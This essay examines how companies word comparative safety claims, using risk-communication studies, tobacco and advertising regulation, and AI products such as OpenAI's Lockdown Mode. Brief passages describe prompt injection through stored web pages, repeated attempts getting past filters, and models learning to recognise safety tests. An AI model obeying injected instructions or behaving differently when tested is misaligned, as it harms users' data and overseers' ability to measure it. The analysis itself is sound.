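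Recalling a number is easier than estimating one, so the study's design partly explains the result. But people who read only a headline do have to estimate, and these participants were well educated, with about 80% holding a degree. Their median estimates, 17 and 9 in 100, were also good, presumably because most people have some idea how common memory problems are. Few people have any idea how often a coding agent overwrites a file, so their guesses about an AI mode could be much worse.

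Farmer and colleagues found no sign that the absolute version was less interesting or harder to follow, so a developer can't easily defend a bare percentage by saying the full figures would bore people.

Most individual users also need to see the rate in each mode, though a company's security team can calculate it from a baseline and the relative reduction. In an earlier study that Farmer and colleagues cite, only 28% of patients given a baseline and a relative reduction correctly identified the absolute benefit. In the same study, 57% would choose a medicine when they saw its relative benefit, and 15% when they saw its absolute benefit.

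The number needed to treat is a poor way to communicate benefit to the public. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* describes a study in which 80% of participants agreed that a medicine was beneficial whatever number they saw, and advises against using the measure with a general audience. "One file saved for every 100 sessions you switch" may suit an engineer who is weighing trade-offs, but probably not a settings screen.

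### Counting in the same hundred

Many researchers recommend natural frequencies, which are counts of cases such as "9 out of 100 people". (Benda and colleagues use the term only for sets of linked counts, like the one below.) Cochrane found that people understood natural frequencies better than percentages by 0.69 standard deviations, but the evidence comes from medical tests, where people have to combine several probabilities.

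An AI safeguard that stops suspicious actions can catch most dangerous actions even if most of its alerts are false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. A check that catches 90% of dangerous actions stops 9 of them. If it also stops 1% of the harmless ones, it raises about 100 false alarms, so only 9 of its 109 alerts, or 8%, are real. A user who knows only the 90% figure may expect most alerts to be real and, after twenty false alarms, may decide the check is broken and switch it off. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer report that doctors often make the same mistake about mammograms, where the test detects 90% of cancers but only about 7 in 76 positive results are cancer.

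For comparing two modes, the scoping review's advice to use the same denominator matters more. People find it easier to compare fractions with the same denominator, such as 5 in 100 and 15 in 100, than fractions with different ones. So "2 in a million against 1 in a million" should work better than "1 in 500,000 against 1 in a million", where the smaller risk has the bigger denominator.

Icon arrays show the same counts in a picture, usually of 100 figures with the affected ones coloured in. According to *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a 2026 review, adding them to the numbers substantially improves understanding, even among people with very low numeracy. The arrays need to include the unaffected figures, because Benda and colleagues found that graphics showing only the affected people consistently make differences look larger. A bar chart comparing 20 harms with 8 in 1,000 sessions has the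 same problem if its axis stops at 20. Icon arrays are impractical for very rare harms, since a harm that occurs twice in a million sessions needs a million icons.

Even absolute figures can be slanted. Benda and colleagues report moderate evidence that people worry less about a side effect when they read "10 in 100, plus 3 more" than when they read "13 in 100 against 10 in 100". A developer that wanted to keep customers in a faster, riskier mode could use the first format to describe that mode's extra harm without writing anything false.

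### How readers hear "95% safer"

Public Health England's estimate of vaping's harm relative to smoking, which came from a panel's judgement, circulated in several wordings. Ayton and Weiss-Cohen (2020), in *Smoking versus vaping*, randomly assigned 303 British adults to read that vaping is "95% safer than smoking", "95% less harmful than smoking" or "5% as harmful as smoking". They then asked how many times as harmful smoking is as vaping. The right answer is 20 (100 ÷ 5).

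| Wording | Chose 20 times (correct) | Chose 95 times |
|---|---|---|
| "95% safer" | 29% | 54% |
| "95% less harmful" | 26% | 62% |
| "5% as harmful" | 45% | 38% |

Participants chose from five answers, including 95, which may have made the mistake more tempting. But everyone saw the same options, so the advantage of "5% as harmful" is real.

The three wordings don't all have the same literal meaning. Something 95% longer than a ruler is 1.95 times as long, so "95% safer" should mean slightly less than twice as safe. Preserving the 20-to-1 ratio would require "1,900% safer", which writers are unlikely to use. "Safer" also suggests that both options are safe to some degree. Ayton and Weiss-Cohen compare it to calling a business that lost £5 million "more profitable" than one that lost £100 million.

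"95% less harmful" is literally correct, but it did no better in the experiment. A newspaper had changed its headline from "safer" to "less harmful" after Ayton complained, and the experiment suggests that the correction didn't help its readers work out the ratio. Nutt and his co-authors preferred to call smoking 20 times as harmful, which states the ratio directly. The experiment didn't test that wording.

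The misunderstanding had little effect on what people would advise. About 80% of each group would recommend vaping to a friend who couldn't quit smoking. When people drew a bar for the harm of vaping beside the bar for smoking, the median height in all three groups was about 10% of the smoking bar's. They understood that the difference was large, and switching makes sense whether smoking is 20 or 95 times as harmful as vaping. But someone deciding whether a safer AI mode is worth an hour's delay needs a better idea of how much safer it is.

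The same mistake would produce a bigger error for smaller reductions. "60% fewer harmful actions" means that the old mode causes 2.5 times as many, so a reader who took it to mean 60 times would be wrong by a factor of 24. Fewer people may make the mistake in this case, but nobody seems to have checked. "4 harmful actions for every 10 in the old mode" is much harder to misread.

Percentage changes from successive updates also can't simply be added together. Ayton and Weiss-Cohen retell a report in The Economist about a four-lane motorway in Mexico City that the government repainted to make six lanes, a 50% increase. Fatal accidents rose, so the government went back to four lanes, a 33% reduction. Officials subtracted one percentage from the other and claimed a net gain of 17%, although the road had the same number of lanes as at the start. A developer that announces 60% fewer harmful actions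 in spring and a further 30% fewer in autumn has achieved a total reduction of 72%, but many customers will remember it as 90%.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

A company may fear that a range will make it look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,122 people. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw either a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

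The vague sentence reduced trust far more than the precise range did. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with no uncertainty stated, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The small drop for the range could have been chance. Trust in the report's writers averaged 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, in the same order.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in its source. Adding the vague sentence instead lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12. In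 a second study, of 2,309 people in Britain, the range had no significant effect on either kind of trust.

However, Kerr and colleagues cite one experiment in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a forecast of COVID deaths given as a range. In their own tests, disclosing uncertainty never increased trust. Even so, a developer should want people to trust an uncertain number a little less, because it is less reliable.

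Readers may also ignore how wide a range is, which is more worrying. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, it didn't significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. A user might then treat "50% fewer, between 37% and 61%" much like "50% fewer, between 76% fewer and 6% more", although in the second case the mode may do nothing. The developer should put that possibility in words: "This mode may not help. Our test was too small to tell."

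These experiments concerned official statistics and science, and readers may be more suspicious of a company describing its own product. Benda and colleagues found no study of how showing uncertainty around a difference between two risks affects trust or intentions.

### What "low risk" means to a reader

Developers often use words alone, without numbers. In medicine, this tends to alarm people. *Words or numbers?*, a meta-analysis of studies of side effects, found that people who read "common" put the chance about 35 percentage points higher than people who saw the number, and people who read "rare" put it about 10 points higher. In European medicine leaflets, "rare" officially means fewer than 1 in 1,000, so an extra 10 points raises the perceived risk to at least 1 in 10, a hundredfold exaggeration.

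Adding a number to a verbal description helps people judge risk. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people who read only a verbal description thought side effects were more likely, and judged their probability less accurately, than people who got both words and a number. The gap was widest for the rarest effects. But in the studies behind the meta-analysis, between 50% and 91% of the people who received a number still failed to give the correct probability.

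A verbal label can persuade people even when it appears beside the number. In *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions*, a randomised trial, adding the words "very low risk" to the numerical risk of a hypothetical vaccine raised the share of people who said they would take it by 3 percentage points, from 65%. The label added the writer's opinion that the risk was small enough to accept. Public health officials may be entitled to offer that opinion about a vaccine, but a company with a product to sell should be more reluctant to, and should give the number so that readers can disagree.

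None of this shows how people understand "lower risk", which describes a difference rather than a level. Benda and colleagues found only two results comparing verbal with numerical descriptions of a difference. Some users may take "lower" to mean "low", and others may wonder what was wrong with the mode they have been using.

### Lockdown Mode and "Elevated Risk"

OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode for organisations in February 2026 and described it as unnecessary for most users. In June it extended the mode to personal accounts and to small businesses that sign up online. The company also began putting an "Elevated Risk" label on a short list of features in ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and its coding agent Codex. The announcement contains no figures for how much risk the mode removes or the labelled features add.

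Users can act on the information about Lockdown Mode and Codex internet access even without a percentage. The June update lists what Lockdown Mode limits or turns off, including live web access, Deep Research, Agent Mode and file downloads. It also names the attack, prompt injection, and the harm, which is private information leaving the conversation. In Codex, the label for internet access comes with an explanation of what changes, what the risks are and when the access is appropriate.

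But users need to know what an "elevated" risk is being compared with and how much higher it is. The obvious comparison is with the same product with the feature off, yet users can't tell from the label whether turning the feature on adds one leak in a thousand sessions or one in a hundred million. Two features with the same label may differ by that much. Some people will also assume that features without a label are safe.

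OpenAI plans to remove a label once it decides that better security has "sufficiently mitigated" the risk for general use. It gives no threshold, so when it removes a label, users won't know whether the danger fell a lot or OpenAI became willing to accept more of it. OpenAI could fix this by publishing a dated note with each removal, giving the test result that justified it.

The lack of a percentage is easier to defend for Lockdown Mode itself, because much of it works by disabling functions. OpenAI calls this "deterministic", meaning the restriction applies every time and doesn't depend on a model's judgement. For instance, web browsing uses only stored pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. A sceptic can test that claim by asking ChatGPT to open a page on a server they control, since a single visit in the server's log would refute it.

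A filter that recognises malicious instructions needs a different kind of claim, such as "blocks 99% of attacks", from a function that is turned off. One miss doesn't refute that claim, and confirming it takes many attacks that resemble real ones. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an attack gets past the filter, but they don't affect a function that is really off.

OpenAI can be certain that Lockdown Mode disables live web browsing, but not that it prevents harm. A stored page can still contain instructions that distort ChatGPT's answer, even if those instructions can no longer use the live web to send data out. Administrators of company accounts can also leave chosen apps available in this mode, and each may be another way for data to leak. OpenAI can therefore say "ChatGPT cannot load live web pages in this mode", but not "your data cannot leak". Its own wording, that the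 mode "reduces the ways" attacks could share information, avoids that guarantee. To give a percentage reduction in leaks, OpenAI would need to know how many leaks used the routes it has closed and how many attackers would find another.

### Whether to say anything

Lynn Kozlowski, an American tobacco researcher, argued in the early 2000s that smokers have a right to know about products that would harm them much less than cigarettes. On this view, telling smokers only that an alternative is "not safe" is inadequate, because that is true of a product that does 95% of the harm of smoking and of one that does 5%, so it gives them no reason to choose between the two. The small print under many chatbots, which reminds users that AI can make mistakes, has the same defect. It applies equally to every mode, so it gives users no reason to switch to a safer one.

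Opponents worry about how comparisons affect behaviour. Ayton and Weiss-Cohen summarise an argument by Kaufman, Suls and Klein that comparing every tobacco product with cigarettes, the worst of them, makes the others look acceptable and encourages smokers to switch when they might have quit. They suggest using no tobacco as the reference. An AI developer that compares its new mode only with an unguarded agent likewise leaves out the option of not giving the agent the job.

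It also matters who presents the figure. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, examined 75 safety documents from three generative AI companies and concluded that they present the companies as responsible stewards while leaving accountability unclear and limiting outside oversight. This is an interpretation of the companies' language, and it doesn't show that any particular figure misleads users. But a weak percentage in such a document adds to the company's authority. Public bodies with nothing to sell also use percentages misleadingly. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives the example of telling women that mammography cuts deaths from breast cancer by 25%, when the same data mean one fewer death per 1,000 women.

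Kozlowski's side can answer that exaggeration is a reason to word the comparison honestly, and that saying nothing also harms people. If a mode would prevent half of the lost files, then each month the developer doesn't announce it, some users lose work they could have kept. For people who want a different reference, a statement can give both comparisons, as in "less harmful than smoking, more harmful than using nothing".

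The critics' best reply is that a developer chooses which comparisons to run and which to publish. A company that tests ten pairs of modes and announces only the two that make it look good hasn't informed users of their options, even if both numbers are right. This is a serious objection to selective publication, but not to publishing comparisons in general. If users have a right to comparative information, that right includes results the company would rather not publish, such as a popular fast mode that loses more files or a new model that does worse than the old one. A developer that withholds those results can't use the right to know to justify advertising the rest.

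So the developer should speak, even on weak evidence, provided that readers can tell from the wording how weak it is.

### One claim, three strengths of evidence

Suppose a company wants to announce that its coding agent's new Careful Mode is "60% safer" than Standard Mode. If it has run a randomised trial in real use, it could write:

> In 8 of every 1,000 sessions, Careful Mode damaged or deleted files that users wanted to keep, compared with 20 of every 1,000 in Standard Mode. That is 12 fewer per 1,000, or 60% fewer (95% confidence interval 52% to 67%). We randomly assigned 40,000 volunteers' accounts, half to each mode, and counted one session per account between January and March. Tasks took about a fifth longer in Careful Mode.

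The rates share a denominator and come before the percentage, so a reader who stops early still sees the more useful figures. The last sentence describes what a user gives up to get the benefit, which they need to know in order to decide.

If the company has only a test on difficult tasks, the same 60% supports a narrower claim:

> We chose 1,000 tasks that often lead to lost files and gave the agent 500 in each mode. It damaged files in 40 tasks in Careful Mode and 100 in Standard Mode. Both rates will be much lower in ordinary work. We expect Careful Mode to prevent some losses there too, but we have not measured how many.

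The interval for this test is a reduction of 44% to 72%. It belongs in the technical report, not the announcement, because readers of the announcement would take it as the range to expect in their own work.

With weak evidence, such as a few engineers' estimates or a trial too small to show a difference, the company should drop the number and describe what the mode does:

> Careful Mode asks you before it deletes or overwrites a file. We think this will prevent some accidents, but we have not yet shown that it does. Keep a backup in either mode.

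This version avoids "lower risk" because the company doesn't have the evidence for it. The sentence about asking works like OpenAI's list of disabled functions, because users can confirm it in a minute, as long as the product really asks every time.

If a settings screen has room for only one line, the developer can shorten the versions to "Damages files in 8 of 1,000 sessions; Standard Mode, 20 of 1,000", "Damaged fewer files in our hardest tests; effect in everyday use unknown" and "Asks before deleting or overwriting files", each with a link to the longer text.

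## Who checks a comparative claim

A user can confirm in a minute that a mode asks before it deletes a file, but no user can confirm that it damages files in 8 sessions per 1,000 rather than 20. Someone else has to check that figure, either before or after the developer publishes it. In the United States, a tobacco company needs permission before it can advertise one product as less harmful than another, whereas an AI developer doesn't, and may have to show its evidence only if a regulator asks.

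### Permission first: ZYN nicotine pouches

On 30 June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates tobacco, allowed Swedish Match to advertise 20 ZYN products as less risky than cigarettes. ZYN is a small pouch of nicotine and flavouring that people hold between the lip and the gum. It is the first nicotine pouch brand to get such permission, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Issues MRTP Orders for 20 Zyn Products* (2026). The company may tell customers that "using ZYN instead of cigarettes puts you at a lower risk of mouth cancer ...".

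The claim has no percentage, but it names the comparator and the harms. The FDA (2026) notes that the permission covers only these 20 products, not nicotine pouches in general.

Congress created this system in 2009, after decades of cigarettes marketed as "light" and "low tar". National Law Review's *FDA Authorizes Modified Risk Claims for ZYN Nicotine Pouches* (2026) explains that it covers both explicit and implied claims, including the words "light", "mild" and "low".

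Swedish Match had to show that ZYN, "as actually used by consumers", would both significantly reduce harm to individual tobacco users and benefit the health of the whole population, including people who don't use tobacco. A product much less harmful than cigarettes can therefore fail this test if most buyers keep smoking too, or if it attracts enough teenagers.

The number of new users it would take to cancel out the benefit from smokers who switch depends on the size of the risk reduction, which the advertised claim doesn't mention. If a pouch did 5% of the harm of smoking, each smoker who switched completely would offset the harm to 19 people who would otherwise have used nothing. If it did 33% of the harm, each switcher would offset the harm to only two. The FDA's review compares the two groups only qualitatively.

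### Borrowing evidence from snus

The first evidence came from Swedish Match's chemical tests of the pouches for 42 harmful or potentially harmful substances. Of these, 36 were at levels too low to measure, according to FDA's *Technical Project Lead (TPL) Review of MRTPAs* (2026). The other six, which included nicotine and formaldehyde, were at levels similar to or below those in comparable smokeless products, or too low to be a likely health risk.

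The company also measured biomarkers in 198 healthy Swedish adults aged 25 to 45. Fifty used only nicotine pouches, 48 used only snus, 50 only smoked and 50 used no tobacco. After 14 days, the pouch users' levels of toxic chemicals were close to those of the non-users and consistently below the smokers'. Their nicotine levels were similar to the smokers' or higher.

This study has serious weaknesses. People had chosen their own products, and the company didn't adjust for differences between the groups. Only about 65% of the pouch users used ZYN, and none used the exact products in the application. The FDA's epidemiologists accepted the study as supporting evidence, but the reviewers who assess addiction set it aside because the company hadn't shown that results for stronger pouches applied to the ones in the application.

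Neither the chemistry nor the biomarkers count disease, and pouches are too new for anyone to have followed lifelong users. Swedish Match therefore relied on bridging, which means using long-term evidence on one product to support a claim about a similar, newer one. The older product was its own brand of snus, the Swedish oral tobacco, which has had permission for the same claim since 2019. The argument goes like this:

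1. In long-term studies, snus users had lower rates of these diseases than smokers.
2. People use ZYN much as they use snus, holding it in the mouth for similar periods and absorbing similar amounts of nicotine.
3. ZYN contains less of nearly every harmful substance that the company measured.
4. ZYN should therefore be no more harmful than snus, and so less harmful than cigarettes.

The FDA accepted this reasoning, and it works well for a claim of "lower risk", which needs only an upper limit on ZYN's harm. It can't produce a percentage for ZYN, because nobody knows how much less harmful ZYN is than snus. Even for snus, a single percentage would be misleading. The table uses figures from the FDA's review, and its last column shows the risk for snus users divided by the risk for smokers.

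| Disease | Snus users' risk compared with non-users | Smokers' risk compared with people who never smoked | Rough reduction with snus instead of cigarettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 0.8 times | 25 times (deaths) | 97% |
| Emphysema and chronic bronchitis | No link found | 22 to 25 times (deaths) | About 96% |
| Mouth cancer | 0.9 times | About 11 times | 92% |
| Heart and artery disease (deaths) | 1.27 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 49% to 58% |
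| Stroke | 1.04 times | 2 times (deaths) | 48% |

These reductions are approximate, since the snus and smoking figures come from different studies and sometimes count different outcomes. The reductions are smaller for heart disease and stroke partly because many people who never use tobacco get those diseases. Someone who never smoked is only 60% to 67% less likely to die of heart and artery disease than a smoker.

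An AI developer could use bridging when it replaces a model. Suppose a randomised trial last year showed that an action check halved the number of lost files. If the same kinds of customers give the new model the same kinds of work, and tests show that the check now misses fewer dangerous actions, the developer has a fair case for saying that the check still lowers the risk, but not for repeating the 50% figure.

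The weak point in checking a comparative claim would be a new kind of failure that the old tests didn't cover. The same worry came up with ZYN nicotine pouches, when a member of the FDA's advisory committee wanted the agency to expand its list of harmful substances to include possible toxins in products that people don't burn.

### Whether people understood the claim

Swedish Match showed 3,450 adults an online advertisement either with or without the claim. Among smokers, fewer than half of those who saw the claim (nearly 48%) correctly said that ZYN carried a lower risk of lung cancer than cigarettes, compared with 44% of those who didn't see it. The company reported no significance tests. If it split the 1,010 smokers evenly between the two versions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 points lower to 10 points higher, so they may have learned nothing from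 the claim.

The claim had a clearer effect on adults aged 21 to 24 who had never regularly used tobacco, and so had nothing to gain from it. Among those who saw the claim, 31.5% thought ZYN had a lower risk of mouth cancer than cigarettes, compared with 21% of those who didn't see it. Few people concluded that ZYN was harmless, though. When asked whether it was "risk free", 82% of smokers and 92% of these young adults answered "false".

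Smokers also have to understand that "instead of cigarettes" means giving up cigarettes entirely, because about a quarter of adults who use nicotine pouches also smoke. The company didn't test this for ZYN. It used its earlier study of snus, which asked smokers how many cigarettes they could still smoke each day and get the lower risk. Among younger smokers, 56% of those who saw the claim correctly answered "zero", compared with 45% of those who didn't. Among older smokers, the figures were 44% and 34%. The FDA called this level of understanding adequate, although more than half of the older smokers who saw the claim got the answer wrong.

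The claim did not change whether people intended to use ZYN or quit smoking. In a separate ten-week study, the share of ZYN users who also smoked fell from 15.9% to 8.1%, but no participants had seen the claim, and 49% of the ZYN users dropped out. If those who kept smoking were more likely to drop out, the fall would look larger than it was.

### The objections, and what happens next

Five American health organisations opposed the application in March 2026. In their letter, American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network's *Comments in Docket No. FDA-2025-N-0835 for Modified Risk Tobacco Product Applications* (2026), they argued that the law requires evidence on each product, and that ZYN differs from snus in its form of nicotine, in having ten flavours instead of three, and in marketing that reaches young people through concerts, motor racing and social media. They also argued that the company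 had to show a benefit from the claim itself, and had no data on how teenagers would react to it. These arguments don't depend on ZYN being as dangerous as smoking.

The advisory committee had already raised several of these points. The minutes, FDA's *Meeting of the Tobacco Products Scientific Advisory Committee* (2026), record that members agreed the evidence supported the claim. But some thought the company relied too heavily on snus, and members generally agreed that there wasn't enough evidence that the claim would lead smokers to switch.

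The FDA replied that study participants had seen the claim only once, that repeated advertising might have more effect, and that smokers could use the information to make better choices. It also had a newer survey of teenagers than its critics did. In 2025, 1.7% of middle and high school students were using nicotine pouches, about the same as the year before, although use among high school students had risen from 1.4% in 2022 to 2.3%.

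There is strong evidence that ZYN is less harmful than cigarettes, but much weaker evidence that advertising this will improve the population's health, because the FDA is counting on a change in behaviour that the company, Swedish Match, looked for and didn't find. The agency partly makes up for this by requiring the company to keep studying how people use ZYN. Under FDA's *Modified Risk Granted Orders* (2026), permission to advertise the claim lasts five years. Swedish Match had 30 days to submit plans for studies of who uses ZYN, whether they stop smoking, and whether they understand that they have to stop. It must also report sales, harm to users, use by teenagers and any unpublished research of its own. The FDA can withdraw the permission if, for example, many more teenagers start using ZYN.

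Approval of a claim about six diseases doesn't cover other harms. According to the FDA's review, calls to American poison centres about nicotine pouches rose from 181 in the second quarter of 2022 to 906 in the first quarter of 2025. Where callers gave an age, about three quarters of the cases were children under five. None died, and three cases were life-threatening or caused severe harm.

### Evidence on file before the advertisement runs

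Most American advertisers don't need permission to make a factual claim, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires them to have evidence for it beforehand, called substantiation. The commission set out this rule in a 1972 case about a sunburn treatment made by Pfizer. A company that tests a claim only after publishing it has broken the rule, even if the claim turns out to be true.

The evidence the company needs depends on the claim. If the company advertises that "tests show" something, it must have those tests. Otherwise the commission considers the type of product and claim, the cost of getting evidence, the benefit if the claim is true, the harm if it is false, and what experts in the field would expect. For health and safety claims, it usually wants scientific tests run by qualified people using accepted methods.

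The commission judges an advertisement by what a reasonable customer would take from it, including what it only implies. If customers read "65% fewer bad responses" to mean that fewer people come to harm, a developer that advertises the figure might have to defend that claim.

In 2025 the FTC applied the rule to Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The commission alleged that independent testing on general text had found 53% accuracy, which is close to chance if half the texts were AI-written. The tool had been built around academic writing, so the 98% figure might have held for essays, but it didn't hold for general text. Under the order, Workado can't advertise the tool's accuracy without reliable evidence, and must keep that evidence.

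Two other cases involved comparisons. Evolv sold AI scanners to schools as a better way to find weapons than metal detectors. The FTC alleged that the scanners missed some weapons and stopped pupils over harmless items. A 2024 settlement bars the company from misrepresenting how the scanners' accuracy and false alarms compare with those of metal detectors. IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition worked without racial or gender bias. It now needs competent testing before it makes claims about how accuracy differs between groups.

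Each of these orders binds only the company that signed it, so customers can learn little from them about other companies' figures. A first offence often brings no fine, because the commission can generally seek civil penalties only when a company breaks an existing order or a specific rule.

### A "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000

In September 2024, Texas used its state consumer law to challenge a safety figure for generative AI. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' records. Such software can hallucinate, meaning that it produces incorrect or misleading output. The company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same number, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative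 AI advertising*. At least four large Texas hospitals used the product. The state's attorney general alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived the hospitals.

By the rule of three, a company needs about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors to show a rate below 1 in 100,000. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had enough to sample. But someone has to compare each sampled summary with the patient's record, which would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each. The error rate also depends on what "severe" means and on whether the company counts errors per summary or per sentence.

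WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) explains that under the settlement, whenever Pieces advertises a measurement of its AI's output in the next five years, it must either disclose what the measurement means and how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces must also tell customers about known limitations and about uses that could cause harm. The settlement imposed no fine, although the law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to National Law Review.

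Pieces denied any wrongdoing and insisted that its hallucination rate was accurate. It told The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*) that the agreement concerned only how it reported that rate, not whether its products were safe, and that the industry had no standard way to classify hallucinations by severity. The lack of a standard is a fair defence against a charge of using the wrong definition, but it is also a good reason to publish the definition, since no hospital could have guessed it.

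The settlement didn't require Texas to prove its allegation or Pieces to prove its figure, so hospitals learned that the figure was disputed but not what the true rate was. Still, Goodwin's *Texas AG Reaches First-of-Its-Kind Settlement With Healthcare AI Company* (2024) points out that states can act in this way without any new law on AI; Texas relied on a statute from 1973.

### Comparisons with rivals in Europe and Britain

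The EU's directive on comparative advertising covers only advertisements that identify a competitor or its products. They must objectively compare features that are relevant, representative and verifiable. In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a dispute between the supermarket chains Lidl and Colruyt that an advertiser can leave the details of a comparison out of the advertisement if it tells readers where they can easily find them and check the comparison.

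An advertisement comparing Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex would have to meet that standard, but one comparing auto mode with manual approval in the same product would not, because it mentions no competitor. The general ban on misleading advertising would still apply, and authorities can demand evidence for factual claims, but the company wouldn't have to let readers check the figure themselves. This gap is strange because rivals have the money and expertise to challenge a false comparison, and ordinary users don't.

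If the same standard applied to comparisons between a company's own modes, Anthropic's 87% figure for planted commands would be easy to check from the published counts. Anthropic would have to publish more data to make its 62% figure for flagged sessions as easy to check, or stop advertising that figure.

In Britain, the advertising industry's code requires companies to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before they publish them, including claims about their own products. The Advertising Standards Authority, which enforces the code, can tell a company to withdraw an advertisement but can't fine it. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine a company that misleads consumers up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

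### How long a wrong percentage can last

For more than twenty years, American officials told cyclists that helmets prevent 85% of head injuries. The figure came from *A Case-Control Study of the Effectiveness of Bicycle Safety Helmets* (Thompson, Rivara and Thompson, 1989), which compared 235 Seattle cyclists who had head injuries with cyclists who had other injuries or had simply had an accident. Of those with head injuries, 7% had worn a helmet, compared with 24% of those treated in emergency rooms for other injuries. Those shares imply that the odds of a head injury were about 76% lower with a helmet. Adjusting for age, experience, the severity of the accident and other differences raised the estimate to 85%, with a confidence interval from 71% to 93%.

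Only about 16 people in the study had a head injury despite wearing a helmet. Helmets were also unusual at the time, so those who wore them may have been more careful in ways that the adjustment missed.

Olivier and Creighton (2017), in *Bicycle injuries and helmet use*, pooled 40 studies and found a smaller benefit. Helmets cut the odds of a head injury by 51% and of a serious head injury by 69%. The 51% is well outside the original interval, which accounted for chance but not for bias. Helmets are clearly worth wearing on either estimate, but the 85% figure implies that 15% of the original risk remains, while the later estimate implies 49%, more than three times as much.

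The Washington Area Bicyclist Association prompted the correction by petitioning the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the road safety regulator, NHTSA, under a law that lets people ask the federal government to correct information it publishes. In 2013 both agencies agreed to remove the 85% claim. The association had to show only that later studies didn't support the estimate the agencies were repeating, not that the original researchers had done anything wrong.

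That law applies to federal agencies, not companies. If an AI developer publishes a safety figure on its website and someone finds a better estimate, that person can write to the developer or complain to a regulator, but neither has to answer within a set time.

### Who can check AI companies now

The FTC has begun to examine AI developers' conduct on safety. CBS News reported in October that the commission had demanded documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies from Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry into possible breaches of consumer protection law (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, Axios reported, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

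The inquiry could cover comparative claims, because the commission can ask for the evidence behind any factual statement to customers. But an investigation isn't a finding that anyone broke the law, and investigators' files usually stay confidential, so users may never learn whether the evidence supported a particular percentage.

Outside assessors are more likely to publish what they find. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed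 scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Under those terms, METR appears free to compare two of Anthropic's deployment modes and publish the result, even if it contradicts the company's own figure. An assessor at OpenAI could do the same only if the agreed scope covers both modes. Neither arrangement requires the developer to have a comparison checked before announcing it. The right to publish is also of little use unless the assessor has the number of sessions and confirmed harms in each mode, which a company might consider confidential.

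Trajectory Labs and Apollo Research have helped test auto mode, but Anthropic chose the comparisons and announced the figures. An assessor that could choose its own comparisons might have started by comparing auto mode with a careful user who reads every prompt, a baseline that Anthropic did not measure.

### When the product changes every few weeks

Swedish Match waited almost 27 months for permission to make its claim. If Anthropic had applied when it launched auto mode in March 2026 and waited as long, it would get an answer in June 2028, long after replacing the models it tested. If permission covered only specific versions, as it does for ZYN, developers would have to apply again for every update, and they would have to choose between keeping an outdated model and saying nothing about safety.

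Delay also keeps true information from people who could use it. ZYN was already the most popular nicotine pouch in the United States when Swedish Match applied in April 2024, but the company couldn't tell smokers that it carried a lower risk than cigarettes while it waited. If an AI developer had to wait that long to tell users about a mode that prevents lost files, users would lose work every day in the meantime.

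A rule requiring AI companies to get approval before making comparative claims would also face a legal obstacle, because American courts are suspicious of rules that stop companies from saying true things. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld a prior-approval rule for claims about tobacco, partly because the industry had misled customers about the relative risk of "light" cigarettes. AI companies have no comparable history, so a similar rule for them would be harder to defend.

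But prior approval makes far more information public than later enforcement does. The FDA's published 48-page review shows that Swedish Match ran no significance tests on people's understanding and lost half of its ZYN users from one study. The Pieces settlement gave hospitals no comparable detail. Enforcement also comes after customers have relied on the figure, and a regulator with limited staff will miss many false claims.

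For fast-changing products, a regulator could approve the method of measurement instead of each result. The FDA does something similar for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and if the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. An AI developer could agree in advance on what to compare the product with, which harm to measure, how to grade the results and the minimum sample size. It would repeat the measurement for each release, publish the result with the underlying counts, and withdraw the old percentage when it retired the old version.

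An approved method would also go out of date as attackers adapt and models learn to recognise the test, so it would need an expiry date and an assessor who could report that it had stopped working. These requirements are excessive for a claim about overwritten files. For that, it is enough that the developer has its evidence ready on the day it publishes and that a regulator can demand it. A claim that a mode is safer for people at risk of suicide should wait a few weeks for an independent check, because a correction would come too late for anyone who had trusted a false figure.
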